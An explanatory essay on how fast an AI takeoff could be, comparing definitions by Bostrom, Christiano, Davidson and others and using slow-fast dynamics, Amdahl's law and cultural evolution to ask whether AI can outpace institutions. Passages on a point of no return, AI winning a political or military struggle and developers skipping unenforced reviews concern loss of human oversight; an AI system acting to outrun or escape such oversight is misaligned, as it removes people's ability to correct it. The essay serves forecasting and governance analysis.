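# Fast and slow AI takeoff: differences in speed between processes, and whether AI development can outpace human institutions

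## What is an AI takeoff, and what counts as fast or slow?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Some researchers doubt that there will be one, and those who expect one give estimates of its length ranging from minutes to centuries. The length matters mainly because people have to act while the takeoff is happening. Courts, legislatures and schools would have time to adjust over thirty years but could do almost nothing in a week. "Fast" and "slow" are relative terms, though, and much of the disagreement about takeoff speed comes from people timing different things.

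### Good's argument

The idea goes back to Irving John Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on code-breaking in the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human being at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and his only proviso was that it be docile.

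The argument for an intelligence explosion does not imply a particular speed, because it includes no assumption about how much better each machine would be than the last or how long each round of design would take. If the gains shrink quickly enough, there is no explosion.

Recursive self-improvement is AI helping to build better AI, which then helps more in turn, with or without human involvement. An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress that results when AI systems do the work of improving AI. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe it in much the same way in *Three types of intelligence explosion*. Both are usually associated with a takeoff, but they need not occur with one. Self-improvement might bring only small gains, and people might push AI past human level at a steady pace with little help from AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario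 Analysis*, a RAND study, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that automate all or nearly all of AI research and development, while granting that existing systems already help in smaller ways, such as writing code. The looser sense suits a discussion of speed better, since the process can speed up every year even with people involved.

### Growth rates and doubling times

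A growth rate is the percentage by which something increases in a year. The doubling time is how long it takes to double, which at a yearly growth rate g is ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, one growing at 19% in four, and one growing at 100% in a single year.

Growth is exponential when its rate stays the same, so every doubling takes equally long. It is super-exponential when the rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose two quantities start at 1 and double in the first year. The exponential one keeps doubling every year and reaches 16 after 48 months. The super-exponential one takes half as long for each doubling as for the last (12 months, then 6, then 3, then 1.5) and reaches 16 after 22.5 months. All its later doublings would finish before month 24, when the formula gives infinity. Mathematicians call this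 a singularity. No real quantity becomes infinite, so something outside the formula must stop the growth before then.

If each doubling takes only 10% less time than the last, the quantity reaches 16 after about 41 months instead of 48. With noisy data, an observer could easily mistake this for ordinary exponential growth, but this curve also reaches infinity, after ten years.

An introductory textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, ties fast takeoff to super-exponential growth. The two often go together in theory, but growth can be very fast without being super-exponential, as when something doubles every week.

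### By the calendar, by output, by tasks

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long AI takes to go from human level to superintelligence. He called a takeoff fast if this takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. He was concerned with how much time people would have to react. In a slow takeoff, governments could respond and developers could test each stage before the next, but in a fast one hardly anyone could do anything. The start and end points are hard to identify, as the forecaster Ajeya Cotra argues on her blog Planned Obsolescence. Both "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level across the board) and "superintelligence" are vague terms, and a system that beats experts at some tasks but fails at others gives no clear moment to start counting.

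In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. If the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling, the takeoff is fast. The definition reflects his expectation that very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI, and that the weaker AI will already be speeding up the economy.

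Under Christiano's rule, a takeoff can be fast even if AI output grows at a steady rate. Suppose people produce 100 units a year, with no growth, and AI output triples yearly. The total first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. Over the four years before that, the total rose from about 101 to 200, which is almost a doubling, so this case sits on the boundary between slow and fast. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling comes when it goes from 12.5 to 125, taking the total from 112.5 to 225. Four years earlier the total was almost exactly 100, so no four-year doubling came first and the takeoff is fast. The total jumps suddenly because AI output was a negligible part of it until shortly before.

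"Slow" is an odd word for what Christiano had in mind. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, six times a 3% rate. The economy would grow as much in four years as it would in a generation at 3%, and a one-year doubling would still follow. For the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo checked estimates of gross world product and found only two apparent exceptions to the rule, both before 3000 BC.

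In a long written exchange about the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that advanced AI could kill everyone, rejected its view. He expected growth to stay near 5% a year until the world ended abruptly. He argued that total output is hard to change. A vaccine already takes only a day to design and the rest of the delay is bureaucratic, so a cleverer designer would add little until AI could get around the bureaucracy altogether. By Christiano's rule, this would be the fastest takeoff imaginable, yet economic statistics would give no warning of it.

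Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy measures takeoff speed by the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the change and could make it within a year if they gave it priority, and that there is enough computing power to run all the copies of the AI. Davidson also considered timing the rise of economic growth from 5% to 30% a year, which is easy to measure, but noted that AI abilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks kept output down.

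Davidson admitted that the 20% threshold was fairly arbitrary. A single isolated success such as automated driving might cross a 5% threshold, and at 50% the economy might already be transformed. He valued the 20% at about $10 trillion a year, since labour earns roughly half of the world's $100 trillion output. His measurement ends about where Bostrom's begins, and he guessed that going from AGI to superintelligence would then take less than a year.

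Davidson's personal estimates for the passage from 20% to 100% were a 20% chance that it would take under ten months, a 50% chance that it would take under three years, and an 80% chance that it would take under ten years. He described these estimates at the time as "massively in flux", and forecasters have since changed both the numbers and the question. Researchers at Forethought, a group Davidson now works with, estimate how many years of AI progress, at the recent pace, an intelligence explosion would fit into one year. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* gives about a 60% chance that better software alone would produce more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. In the full paper, the researchers call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put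 much faith in the specific figures.

Others measure the time between named milestones. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) runs from an "Automated Coder", meaning full automation of coding, to superintelligence. These forecasts can be very sensitive to the assumed shape of growth. METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, criticizes the AI Futures model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) because one of its 33 parameters, which governs whether progress is super-exponential, could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters. Definitions matter nearly as much. Cotra's test for full automation of AI research is whether the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress. She writes in Planned Obsolescence that for anyone expecting such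 a milestone within a few years, a different definition can easily double or triple the forecast time.

### The case against timing output

Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, is a better thing to watch than economic output. AI abilities would cause both that loss and any economic boom, but the abilities involved and the delays before they take effect could differ. AI may gain the skills needed to win a political or military struggle before it gains those needed to speed up a whole economy. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run could advise a faction, while mass automation requires AI cheaper than the workers it replaces. Growth also requires new factories and products. And a state might keep its best AI to itself, so that research advanced quickly while output grew slowly.

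Kokotajlo offered a historical parallel. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet by his reading growth in world output did not accelerate until about 1850. A critic replied that world totals hide earlier acceleration in the leading countries. Britain's population, for example, grew by about 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, compared with 0.14% over the previous five centuries. Kokotajlo conceded that the episode supported his argument less than he had thought.

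The objection depends only on there being two different delays, not on the parallel. Kokotajlo goes further. He thinks the point of no return will probably come before growth speeds up, with a good chance that it comes years before, though he allows that it could also come years after. He would instead judge whether a takeoff was slow by conditions in the run-up to the point of no return: whether there had been alarming accidents, whether the people in charge understood the risk, whether several projects were competing or one was far ahead, how varied the AI systems were, and how strange the world had already become. He admits that he has no precise criteria for this, so it is much harder to apply than Christiano's rule, which at least lets two people who disagree find out later who was right.

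### Slow by one measure, fast by another

In one imaginary takeoff, AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks appears in year 0, AI that can do all of them in year 3, and superintelligence in year 4. Firms adopt AI cautiously, so world output grows at 4% a year until the end of year 6 and then doubles in a year. In another, AI takes ten years to go from 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. Firms use each advance immediately, so output grows by 20% a year in the last four of those years. Three days after AI reaches human level, a breakthrough produces superintelligence, and output doubles within the following year.

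| Measure | First takeoff | Second takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: human level to superintelligence | One year: moderate | Three days: fast |
| Davidson: 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Three years | Ten years |
| Christiano: four-year doubling before a one-year doubling? | No: fast | Yes: slow |

Bostrom and Christiano rank the two in opposite order, and neither is mistaken. Someone worried about losing control in the last few days should fear the second more, while someone who wants economic changes to provide warning should fear the first more.

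Much of the confusion comes from using "slow" to mean "smooth". The online essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than a jumpy one. Scott Alexander's review of Davidson's work, *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten), compares a smooth takeoff to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski.

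Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by progress in physical technology. If AI became able in 2028 to do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, her measure would be how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields then made in each calendar year. On the fast view, months of software improvement lead to a superhuman AI, which then produces centuries' worth of technology in months or even days. The slow view expects a delay, because the feedback loop of AI improving AI is incomplete until machines also do the physical work behind AI, such as making chips. According to Planned Obsolescence, even the slow version leads to an unrecognisable world within a few years. The view furthest from a fast takeoff is that of the sceptics, who expect automated science to speed research up modestly or merely stop it from slowing down.

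### What AI can do, how widely people use it, how society responds

Most of these measures track only one process, but at least three can move at different speeds. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside one company, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

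Electricity had a long gap of this kind, with productivity gains in American manufacturing coming two to four decades after its first adoption. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI must repeat this, since software spreads over existing networks (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and a capable enough system might help with its own deployment. Experts do seem to expect a long gap. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and for the full automation of labour it was 2116, though the wording of the questions probably explains some of the 69-year difference. Davidson also expected use to lag behind ability, but by less. He guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100%, and that firms would take about ten years to go from using it for 20% of tasks to over 95%, provided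 that it stayed under human control.

Society's response to AI is a separate process from AI's effects on society. A parliament can legislate in response to a forecast, before any system is deployed, or it can wait for unemployment figures. Sarma and colleagues think the right trigger depends on the danger. Labour and education policy can follow economic data, because there is more time to observe and adjust. Safety and security rules have to follow what the systems can do, since a dangerous capability can do harm even when only one laboratory has it.

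## What happens when one process runs much faster than another?

AI abilities, their use and society's response to them also affect one another. Ecologists and mathematicians have long studied pairs of linked processes, one fast and one slow. The outcome depends on how much faster one process is and whether it has to wait for the other.

### Characteristic time

The characteristic time of a process is the time it takes to change substantially, such as the doubling time of something that grows steadily or the response time of something that adjusts to a change. Two linked processes have a separation of timescales when one's characteristic time is many times shorter than the other's. There is no exact threshold, but a factor of two is too small and a factor of a hundred is enough.

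Ludwig, Jones and Holling (1978), in *Qualitative Analysis of Insect Outbreak Systems*, separated fast and slow processes to explain outbreaks of the spruce budworm, a moth whose caterpillars strip the balsam firs of eastern North America. The budworm can multiply several hundredfold in a few years, so its characteristic time is a matter of months. A fir needs seven to ten years to replace its foliage and lives for 100 to 150 years without budworm attacks. They first treated the forest as fixed to work out what the budworm would do, then treated the budworm population as already settled to work out how the forest would change.

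Their equation for the budworm is

dB/dt = rB(1 − B/K) − βB²/(α² + B²)

where B is the density of budworm, r is its growth rate and K is the density that the food supply can support. The last term is the number that birds eat. It levels off at β because a bird can eat only so much, and α sets the density at which the birds start to be full. In some forests this equation allows two stable densities, a low one at which birds hold the budworm down and a high one at which the budworm runs short of food. An unstable balance lies between them. As the trees grow, the low density and the unstable one move together, meet and disappear, and the budworm shoots up to the high density.

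Ludwig and colleagues reduced the equation's parameters to two numbers, Q = K/α and R = αr/β. As the trees put out more branches, R rises and Q stays the same. With Q set to 10 for illustration, the budworm can no longer stay at a low density once R reaches about 0.56. It then multiplies nearly sevenfold before the forest has had time to change much. The outbreak continues when R falls back below 0.56 and ends only when R is down to about 0.38, by which time the trees have lost nearly a third of their branches.

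Someone who counted caterpillars every week would see the forest as a fixed background, while someone who measured the trees once every twenty years would find that a caterpillar outbreak had appeared without warning between two visits.

### The general form

Kuehn (2011), in *A Mathematical Framework for Critical Transitions*, reviews the standard way of writing such systems:

dx/dt = F(x, y)

dy/dt = ε G(x, y)

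Here x is the fast quantity and y the slow one. F and G are the rules for how x and y change, given the present values of both. The small number ε is roughly the ratio of the fast quantity's characteristic time to the slow one's. For a budworm population that changes in three months and foliage that takes ten years, ε is about 1/40.

If ε shrinks to zero, the second equation becomes dy/dt = 0, so y stays constant and only x moves, as in the frozen forest. To follow the slow process instead, we measure time in units suited to y by setting τ = εt. The first equation is then ε dx/dτ = F(x, y), which becomes F(x, y) = 0 as ε shrinks to zero. This means x is always at its balance for the current value of y, and it moves along with y as y drifts. If that balance disappears, x moves to another state, which takes no time on the slow time scale. Kuehn proposes this switch from slow to fast motion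 as a precise definition of a tipping point.

In real systems, ε is above zero, so the picture is an approximation. Kuehn quotes a theorem by Fenichel showing that the error is roughly proportional to ε as long as the balance is far from the point where it disappears.

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, described a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After several hours, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is nearly uniform. Over an afternoon, the rooms barely affect one another, and over a week, one temperature per room is enough to describe the building. Simon called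 such systems nearly decomposable.

Heat obeys the same physics everywhere in the building, and temperatures across the whole building even out slowly only because the rooms are weakly connected. Simon thought organisations probably work in a similar way. People talk mostly to others in their own department, and executives higher up plan further ahead and deal with one another less often. If he was right, a government can respond slowly even when every official in it works fast.

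### A slow institution following a fast technology

The budworm soon runs out of food, and the slowly changing forest can then respond to a settled insect population. AI abilities might instead keep growing for a long time, so institutions would have to keep adapting. A simple model, made up here and not fitted to any data, illustrates this.

Let C be the capability of AI systems and I the level of capability that an institution's rules and skills are suited to. C grows exponentially at a continuous rate g, which is ln 2 divided by the doubling time. The institution moves towards C at a speed proportional to the gap:

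dI/dt = (C − I)/T

T is the response time. If C stopped growing, the institution would close about 63% of the gap in T years and 95% of it in 3T years.

After an initial period, I grows at the same rate as C and remains a fixed fraction of it. Call the fraction k, so that I = kC. Then dI/dt = gkC, and the equation becomes gkC = (C − kC)/T. Dividing by C and rearranging gives

I/C = 1/(1 + gT)

The delay is the number of years since C was at I's current level. C was smaller by a factor of 1 + gT at that time, so the delay is ln(1 + gT)/g years.

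The table uses a response time of three years. The last column gives the delay as a number of doublings of C.

| C doubles every | Share of current capability the institution fits | Delay in years | Delay in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 91% | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 years | 49% | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 4 months | 14% | 0.95 | 2.9 |
| 12 days | 1.6% | 0.2 | 6.0 |

As the technology speeds up, the institution's rules are fewer years out of date but suit less and less of what exists. If capability doubles every four months, the rules may suit the systems of less than a year ago, but today's systems are seven times as capable.

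The product gT measures the separation of timescales. At a two-year doubling time it is about 1, so the timescales are hardly separated, but the institution already fits only half of current capability. With four-month doublings, an institution that starts out perfectly suited to the technology fits only about a fifth of it after just one year.

If g keeps rising, the fraction falls towards zero. In the bottom row of the table, g is ten times higher than in the row above. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes conditions under which the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half after full automation of AI research. Returns to research effort would have to stay as high as they have been historically, and no other bottleneck could emerge. The paper treats both conditions as uncertain.

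The result depends on exponential growth. If C rose by the same amount every year, the gap would settle at T times that amount and the delay at three years, however fast C rose. The institution would then fit a larger share of C each year.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that an institution adjusts a little every day, but a legislature more often spends years on one act. Suppose a law takes three years to pass and suits the systems that existed when drafting began. If capability, C, doubles every two years, the law fits 35% of current capability on the day it takes effect. If C doubles every four months, it doubles nine times before that day, and the law fits 0.2%. The delay is three years in both cases, so the reassuring fall in the third column of the table depends on continuous adjustment.

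*Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026) instead models the institution's response as an S-shaped curve. Little happens during a starting lag L, and the response then goes from 10% to 90% complete over a duration D. With a lag of two years and a duration of four, the response is 10% complete in year 2, 50% in year 4 and 90% in year 6. This captures the slow start that the simple model lacks, but the curve levels off at a fixed maximum, which suits a single reform better than a target that keeps moving.

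The model also assumes that a bad fit does no lasting damage. Whenever C stops growing, the institution catches up, however far behind it was. A biological population, by contrast, dies out if it suits its surroundings badly enough. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, a review of the theory, covers an almost identical case, in which a population's average trait approaches its new best value exponentially after a sudden environmental change. If the change is bad enough to make the population shrink, the population must adapt before it dies out, and it can survive only if it was large to begin with and the initial mismatch was not too great.

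Biologists also model cases where the best value of a trait moves at a constant speed and the population trails it by a constant amount. *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient* compares this lag with a critical lag, the lag at which a population can only just replace itself. *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* gives a median time to extinction of 141 generations under steady change in one direction. Long-term survival was common only where the environment changed slowly.

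Some systems can follow a slow change in their conditions but fall into a different state if the same change happens faster than some critical rate. *Rate-Induced Tipping* (Wieczorek, Xie and Ashwin, 2021) analyses such systems. Certain nerve cells, for example, tolerate a very high voltage that builds up gradually and fire only when the voltage rises quickly. Peatlands may suddenly release their carbon if the air warms too fast. Sometimes the system returns to its old state afterwards and sometimes it never does. Wieczorek and colleagues also point out that a system that settles quickly may still fail to follow a slower change, because a small change in conditions can move the stable state a long way, and the system then has to cover the whole distance.

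By analogy, a court system might cope with a large number of AI-written lawsuits spread over twenty years but collapse if the same number arrived in two. Nobody has the equations for a court system, so the mathematics cannot establish this, but it does show that we can't assume an institution able to handle a change slowly can handle it at any speed.

The model also makes the institution purely reactive. If it aimed at a forecast instead, it would have to target the level C will reach one delay later to fit current capability fully. That means forecasting 2.1 years ahead with a two-year doubling time and 0.95 years ahead with a four-month one. The shorter forecast would be no easier, because the institution would have to prepare for systems seven times as capable as any in existence. If it expected doublings every two years when they were happening every four months, it would fit only 19%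 of current capability, compared with 14% if it were purely reactive.

A forecast can also be wrong about the kind of change to expect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI capabilities improve from month to month while major legislation takes years, and gives the example of rules for systems trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can improve a system by using more computing power when it answers questions, so a training threshold may miss some of the systems it was meant to cover.

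Institutions also have to notice a change before they can respond to it. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) covers robots and other AI systems that act physically. It defines governance lag as both a delay and a mismatch in capability, which the table also separates, and adds a lag in observing the change. A regulator might respond promptly to every robot it knows about and still be far behind, because firms report only a small share of the robots they use.

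An institution can also shorten its response time, T. The fit depends only on the product of g and T, so it stays the same if the institution speeds up in proportion to g. For example, when the doubling time falls from two years to four months, the institution keeps a 49% fit if it cuts its response time from three years to six months.

### When one step has to wait for another

In the model, the two processes run in parallel, and C grows at the same rate whatever the institution does. The result is very different if they are steps in a sequence, where each must finish before the next can begin.

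Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, applied this reasoning to machines built from many processors. He observed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were housekeeping, such as moving data around, which seemed to have to be done in order. He thought designers might halve this work but were highly unlikely to cut it to a third. Halving it would leave 20% of the original work, so a job would still take at least a fifth of its original time, however fast the rest became. Amdahl put the upper limit at five to seven times the speed of sequential processing. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless the sequential part gets faster by nearly as much.

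His paper contains no equations, but Amdahl's law is now usually written as

speedup = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time that goes on the part being speeded up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a research project consists of nine months of thinking followed by one month of experiments, so that p = 0.9. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the project takes 1.9 months and the overall gain is 5.3 times. Thinking a hundred times faster makes the gain 9.2 times. Even instantaneous thinking leaves the month of experiments, so the gain can never exceed tenfold.

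As one part of a project speeds up, speeding it up further helps less. Once the thinking is a hundred times faster, experiments take up 92% of the project. Doubling the speed of thought again would raise the overall speedup from 9.2 to 9.6 times, while halving the time for experiments would raise it to 17 times. The overall speedup is even smaller when the faster part took up little of the original time. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, considers a case in which writing a candidate design takes 20% of the time. Doing that step twenty times faster makes the whole job only 1.235 times faster. The paper presents this as arithmetic, not as a measurement of real hardware projects, and adds that real workflows are not serial.

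*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to people working with AI agents. The routine parts of a task can be split among any number of agents, but the parts that need new human judgement remain sequential, so adding agents eventually stops helping. As a counterpoint, the paper cites John Gustafson's 1988 reply to Amdahl, that people with faster machines often take on more work instead of finishing the same work sooner. In the research example, a laboratory with enough equipment could run a hundred independent month-long experiments at once and have all the results in a month. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, the laboratory can do only twelve a year, however much equipment it buys.

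*Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) points out that Amdahl's formula also assumes a fixed split between fast and slow work. But people who have plenty of one input often find ways to use less of another. Researchers who can think much faster might choose their experiments better and need fewer of them, or replace some with calculation. How far this can go depends on what economists call the complementarity of the inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies this idea to AI research, where the question is whether better AI systems can make up for a shortage of human labour, data or computing power for experiments. If they can, the slow input holds progress back less than the formula implies.

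Whether two processes run in sequence or side by side can depend on what people decide. Suppose each doubling of AI capability takes four months of research, and a regulator needs eight months to review the result. If the law forbids further development until the review is over, capability doubles once a year. Making research ten times faster shortens the doubling time only to 8.4 months, and instantaneous research would shorten it only to eight. If developers can continue during the review, research that is ten times faster doubles capability every twelve days, and the regulator is soon reviewing systems dozens of doublings out of date.

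A fast process can pull ahead of a slower one only where it does not have to wait for it. People can pass on a new tool or custom without waiting for their genes to change, which is how cultural change could outpace biological evolution. Some steps in AI research can go ahead at once, while others have to wait. Certain waits are also easier to avoid than others. A company cannot skip the weeks that a chemical reaction takes, but it can skip a review if nobody enforces it.

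## Did cultural change really outrun biological evolution?

Cultural evolution is change in the knowledge, skills and customs that people pass on through learning rather than genes. Anthropologists have long assumed that it is faster than biological evolution, and use this to explain how a single species can live in both the Amazon and the Arctic. Nobody had compared the two speeds systematically until 2012. Measurements since then mostly support the assumption, but the gap is smaller than most people would guess, and it depends heavily on which animals and which parts of culture researchers compare.

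### Why genetic change is slow

Natural selection can only work on variants that exist, and mutations do not arise in response to a population's needs. Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, give a human mutation rate of about one per two billion letters of DNA per year. At that rate, a population of 10,000 people, which carries 20,000 copies of each gene, gets a mutation at any particular letter about once in 100,000 years.

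*Summary statistics and approximate bayesian computation are comparable to convolutional neural networks*, a study of how long genes take to spread, notes that chance removes most beneficial mutations. The first carrier may die young or happen to pass on the other copy of the gene. A mutation with a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of surviving. On these figures, the population would wait about five million years for one specific mutation to arise and take hold. Real populations rarely wait that long, because many different mutations may have the same effect and selection can often start from variants already present.

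Genes also pass only from parent to child. A woman with a useful variant cannot give it to her neighbour or to grown-up children who did not inherit it, so it can become common only if its carriers leave more descendants than other people do. That happens one generation at a time, and a human generation is about 25 years.

Let s be the advantage of a variant, so that for every copy that the ordinary version leaves in the next generation, the new version leaves 1 + s. The ratio of new copies to old then grows by a factor of 1 + s per generation. In a population of N people, the ratio starts at about 1 to 2N, when there is a single new copy, and ends at about 2N to 1, when a single old copy remains. It has to grow by a factor of (2N)², which takes about

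(2/s) ln(2N)

generations. With s = 1% and N = 10,000, this is about 2,000 generations, or 50,000 years. A population ten times as large needs only about 460 generations more, but a variant with a tenth of the advantage takes ten times as long.

*Sweeps in time*, a population genetics paper, uses a slightly different formula, (2/s) ln(2Ns), which gives about 1,060 generations, or 26,500 years. The time is shorter because the variants that avoid being lost by chance tend to be those that multiplied unusually fast while they were rare. Both estimates are at least five times the length of recorded history.

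Some genes spread much faster. Most mammals stop being able to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, after weaning. Most people in Europe who can digest it as adults owe this to a change in one letter of DNA. *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe* (Itan, Powell and colleagues, 2009) describes the variant as recent, strongly selected, and very rare or absent among the first farmers of central Europe. Ancient DNA suggests that it became common between 3000 BC and AD 1200, according to *Discoveries and advances in plant and animal genomics*. Today, 71% to 80% of people in Germany and Austria carry it, as *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele* reports. A carrier needs only one copy, so about half of all copies of the gene there must be the new version.

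If the variant made up 1% of copies in 3000 BC and half of them by AD 1200, its carriers must have had about 3% more surviving children than other people in every generation. The 1% is a guess, but other plausible starting frequencies give similar results. An advantage that large is exceptional, and the change still took about 170 generations.

### Why culture can move faster

People can learn from anyone, so a child can copy a parent, an unrelated elder or another child. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, compares this to the spread of an epidemic disease. If one person knows a technique, and everyone who knows it teaches it to one new person a year, the number who know it doubles every year, and all 10,000 people in a population know it within 14 years. This can happen even if the people who know the technique have no more children than anyone else.

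People also keep learning throughout their lives, so they can abandon methods that fail and deliberately improve others, whereas they receive their genes only once. A potter whose pots keep cracking can try thicker walls the same week and teach an apprentice only the version that worked. Biological evolution depends on a useful mutation arising by chance and then spreading over generations because its carriers leave more children.

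Some knowledge also exists outside people's bodies, in tools, buildings and writing. Unlike a gene, which disappears with its last carrier, a method can survive in a book and be relearned centuries after everyone who practised it has died.

Many animals have traditions, such as local ways of getting food, but human culture is cumulative. People build on earlier inventions until they have skills that nobody could have invented alone. This is commonly called the "ratchet effect", the term used in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*.

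Waring and Wood compare the speeds of the two kinds of inheritance with an equation from animal breeding:

ΔZ = h²S/G

In the equation ΔZ = h²S/G, ΔZ is the yearly change in a trait's average value, S is how far the individuals who pass the trait on differ from the average, h² is the share of that difference that the next generation inherits, and G is the generation time in years. For culture, G is the average time between learning something and passing it on. Suppose the people who pass on a trait, such as their height or the length of the arrows they make, exceed the average by 2 cm, and the next generation inherits a third of that difference. The average then rises by about 0.03 cm a year if a generation lasts 25 years, and by about 0.67 cm a year if it lasts one.

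Waring and Wood argue that all three quantities can favour culture, but only the generation time clearly does. Learners raise S by choosing the best teachers and lower it by averaging over many. Copying errors reduce h², while teaching and correction increase it. People can pass on what they learn within a few seconds, and children teach each other long before they can have children.

Social pressure slows cultural change. Perreault points out that communities often punish people who break with custom and that people tend to conform anyway. It was therefore not obvious how fast culture would change in practice.

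### Arrowheads and animal bodies

Perreault collected 573 rates of change for human artefacts, mostly from North American archaeology, including the length of stone arrowheads, the thickness of pottery, the diameter of clay pipe stems and the length of longhouses. He compared them with 503 rates for the body dimensions of wild and fossil animals. He measured the rates in darwins. One darwin is a change by a factor of e (about 2.72) in a million years. A rate in darwins is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new average to the old, divided by the time between them in millions of years. If average arrowhead length increases from 30 mm to 33 mm in a century, the rate is about 950 darwins.

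The artefacts averaged 4,709 darwins and the animals 3,187, but these simple averages are misleading because measured rates fall as the time between measurements grows. A finch population whose beaks thicken in a drought and thin again in wet years changes quickly from one year to the next but hardly at all over a century. Bodies also stop changing once they suit their surroundings, which lowers the average rate over longer intervals. Biologists already knew this about animals, and Perreault found the same pattern in artefacts. When the interval is ten times longer, the rate falls about fourfold for artefacts and about sixfold for animals. He therefore fitted a line to each group and compared the two at equal intervals.

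| Time between measurements | Animal bodies (darwins) | Artefacts (darwins) | Artefacts relative to animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a month | 76,104 | 76,104 | 1.0 |
| One year | 14,707 | 21,989 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 years | 61 | 349 | 5.7 |

Animal and artefact dimensions both typically change by about 1% over a month. Over a thousand years, an animal dimension changes by about 6% and an artefact dimension by about 42%. Culture's lead therefore comes mostly from change that continues in one direction for longer, and it is barely visible from one year to the next.

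Most of these animals reproduce much faster than people do, so Perreault also calculated change per generation, taking 20 years for humans and leaving out the fossils, whose generation times are uncertain. By this measure, artefacts changed faster than animals at every interval. His fitted equation implies that they changed about 35 times faster over an interval of one year, and slightly more than that over longer ones. This is a better estimate of how much faster culture changes than human biology, if we assume that a moth with a human lifespan would change as much per generation as a real moth does.

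The factor could be too low. Archaeologists often cannot tell a rapid change in customs from the arrival of a different people, so Perreault included only places where the same population seemed to have stayed, and the fastest cultural changes may be missing. He also measured only dimensions, which would not capture a change such as a community replacing bows with rifles. On the biological side, some short-term changes in animals may come from better food or weather rather than from their genes, which would make biological evolution look faster than it is.

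Archaeologists can usually date recent objects more precisely than ancient ones, so they measure recent change over shorter intervals. Measured rates tend to be higher over shorter intervals, so recent change looks faster. Perreault thinks this could explain at least part of the apparent acceleration of material culture towards the present.

### Pop songs and finches

In 2020, Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues at Imperial College London reported that four kinds of modern culture had changed about as fast as wild animals, which seemed to contradict Perreault's result. Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution* lists their data as 17,094 songs from the American charts (1960–2010), 2,210 car models sold in the United States (1950–2010), 2,203 novels (1840–1890) and 170,577 clinical articles in the British Medical Journal (1960–2008). For each kind,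 the researchers tracked scores of traits over time, such as loud guitar in songs, engine power in cars and the topics of novels and articles. They compared the rates of change with those of animals that biologists had followed for decades, including Darwin's finches and the scarlet tiger moth.

The animals were not typical, because biologists had chosen to study them in the hope of seeing evolution happen. Lambert and colleagues treated their rates as close to the upper limit for living things. Still, many people would expect fifty years of pop music to change faster than a finch's beak. Leroi's explanation is that people like some novelty but not too much. When charts have had little guitar rock for a while, it sounds fresh and musicians imitate it. Then audiences tire of it, and it fades until the next revival. The average therefore changes slowly, even though each swing may be quick.

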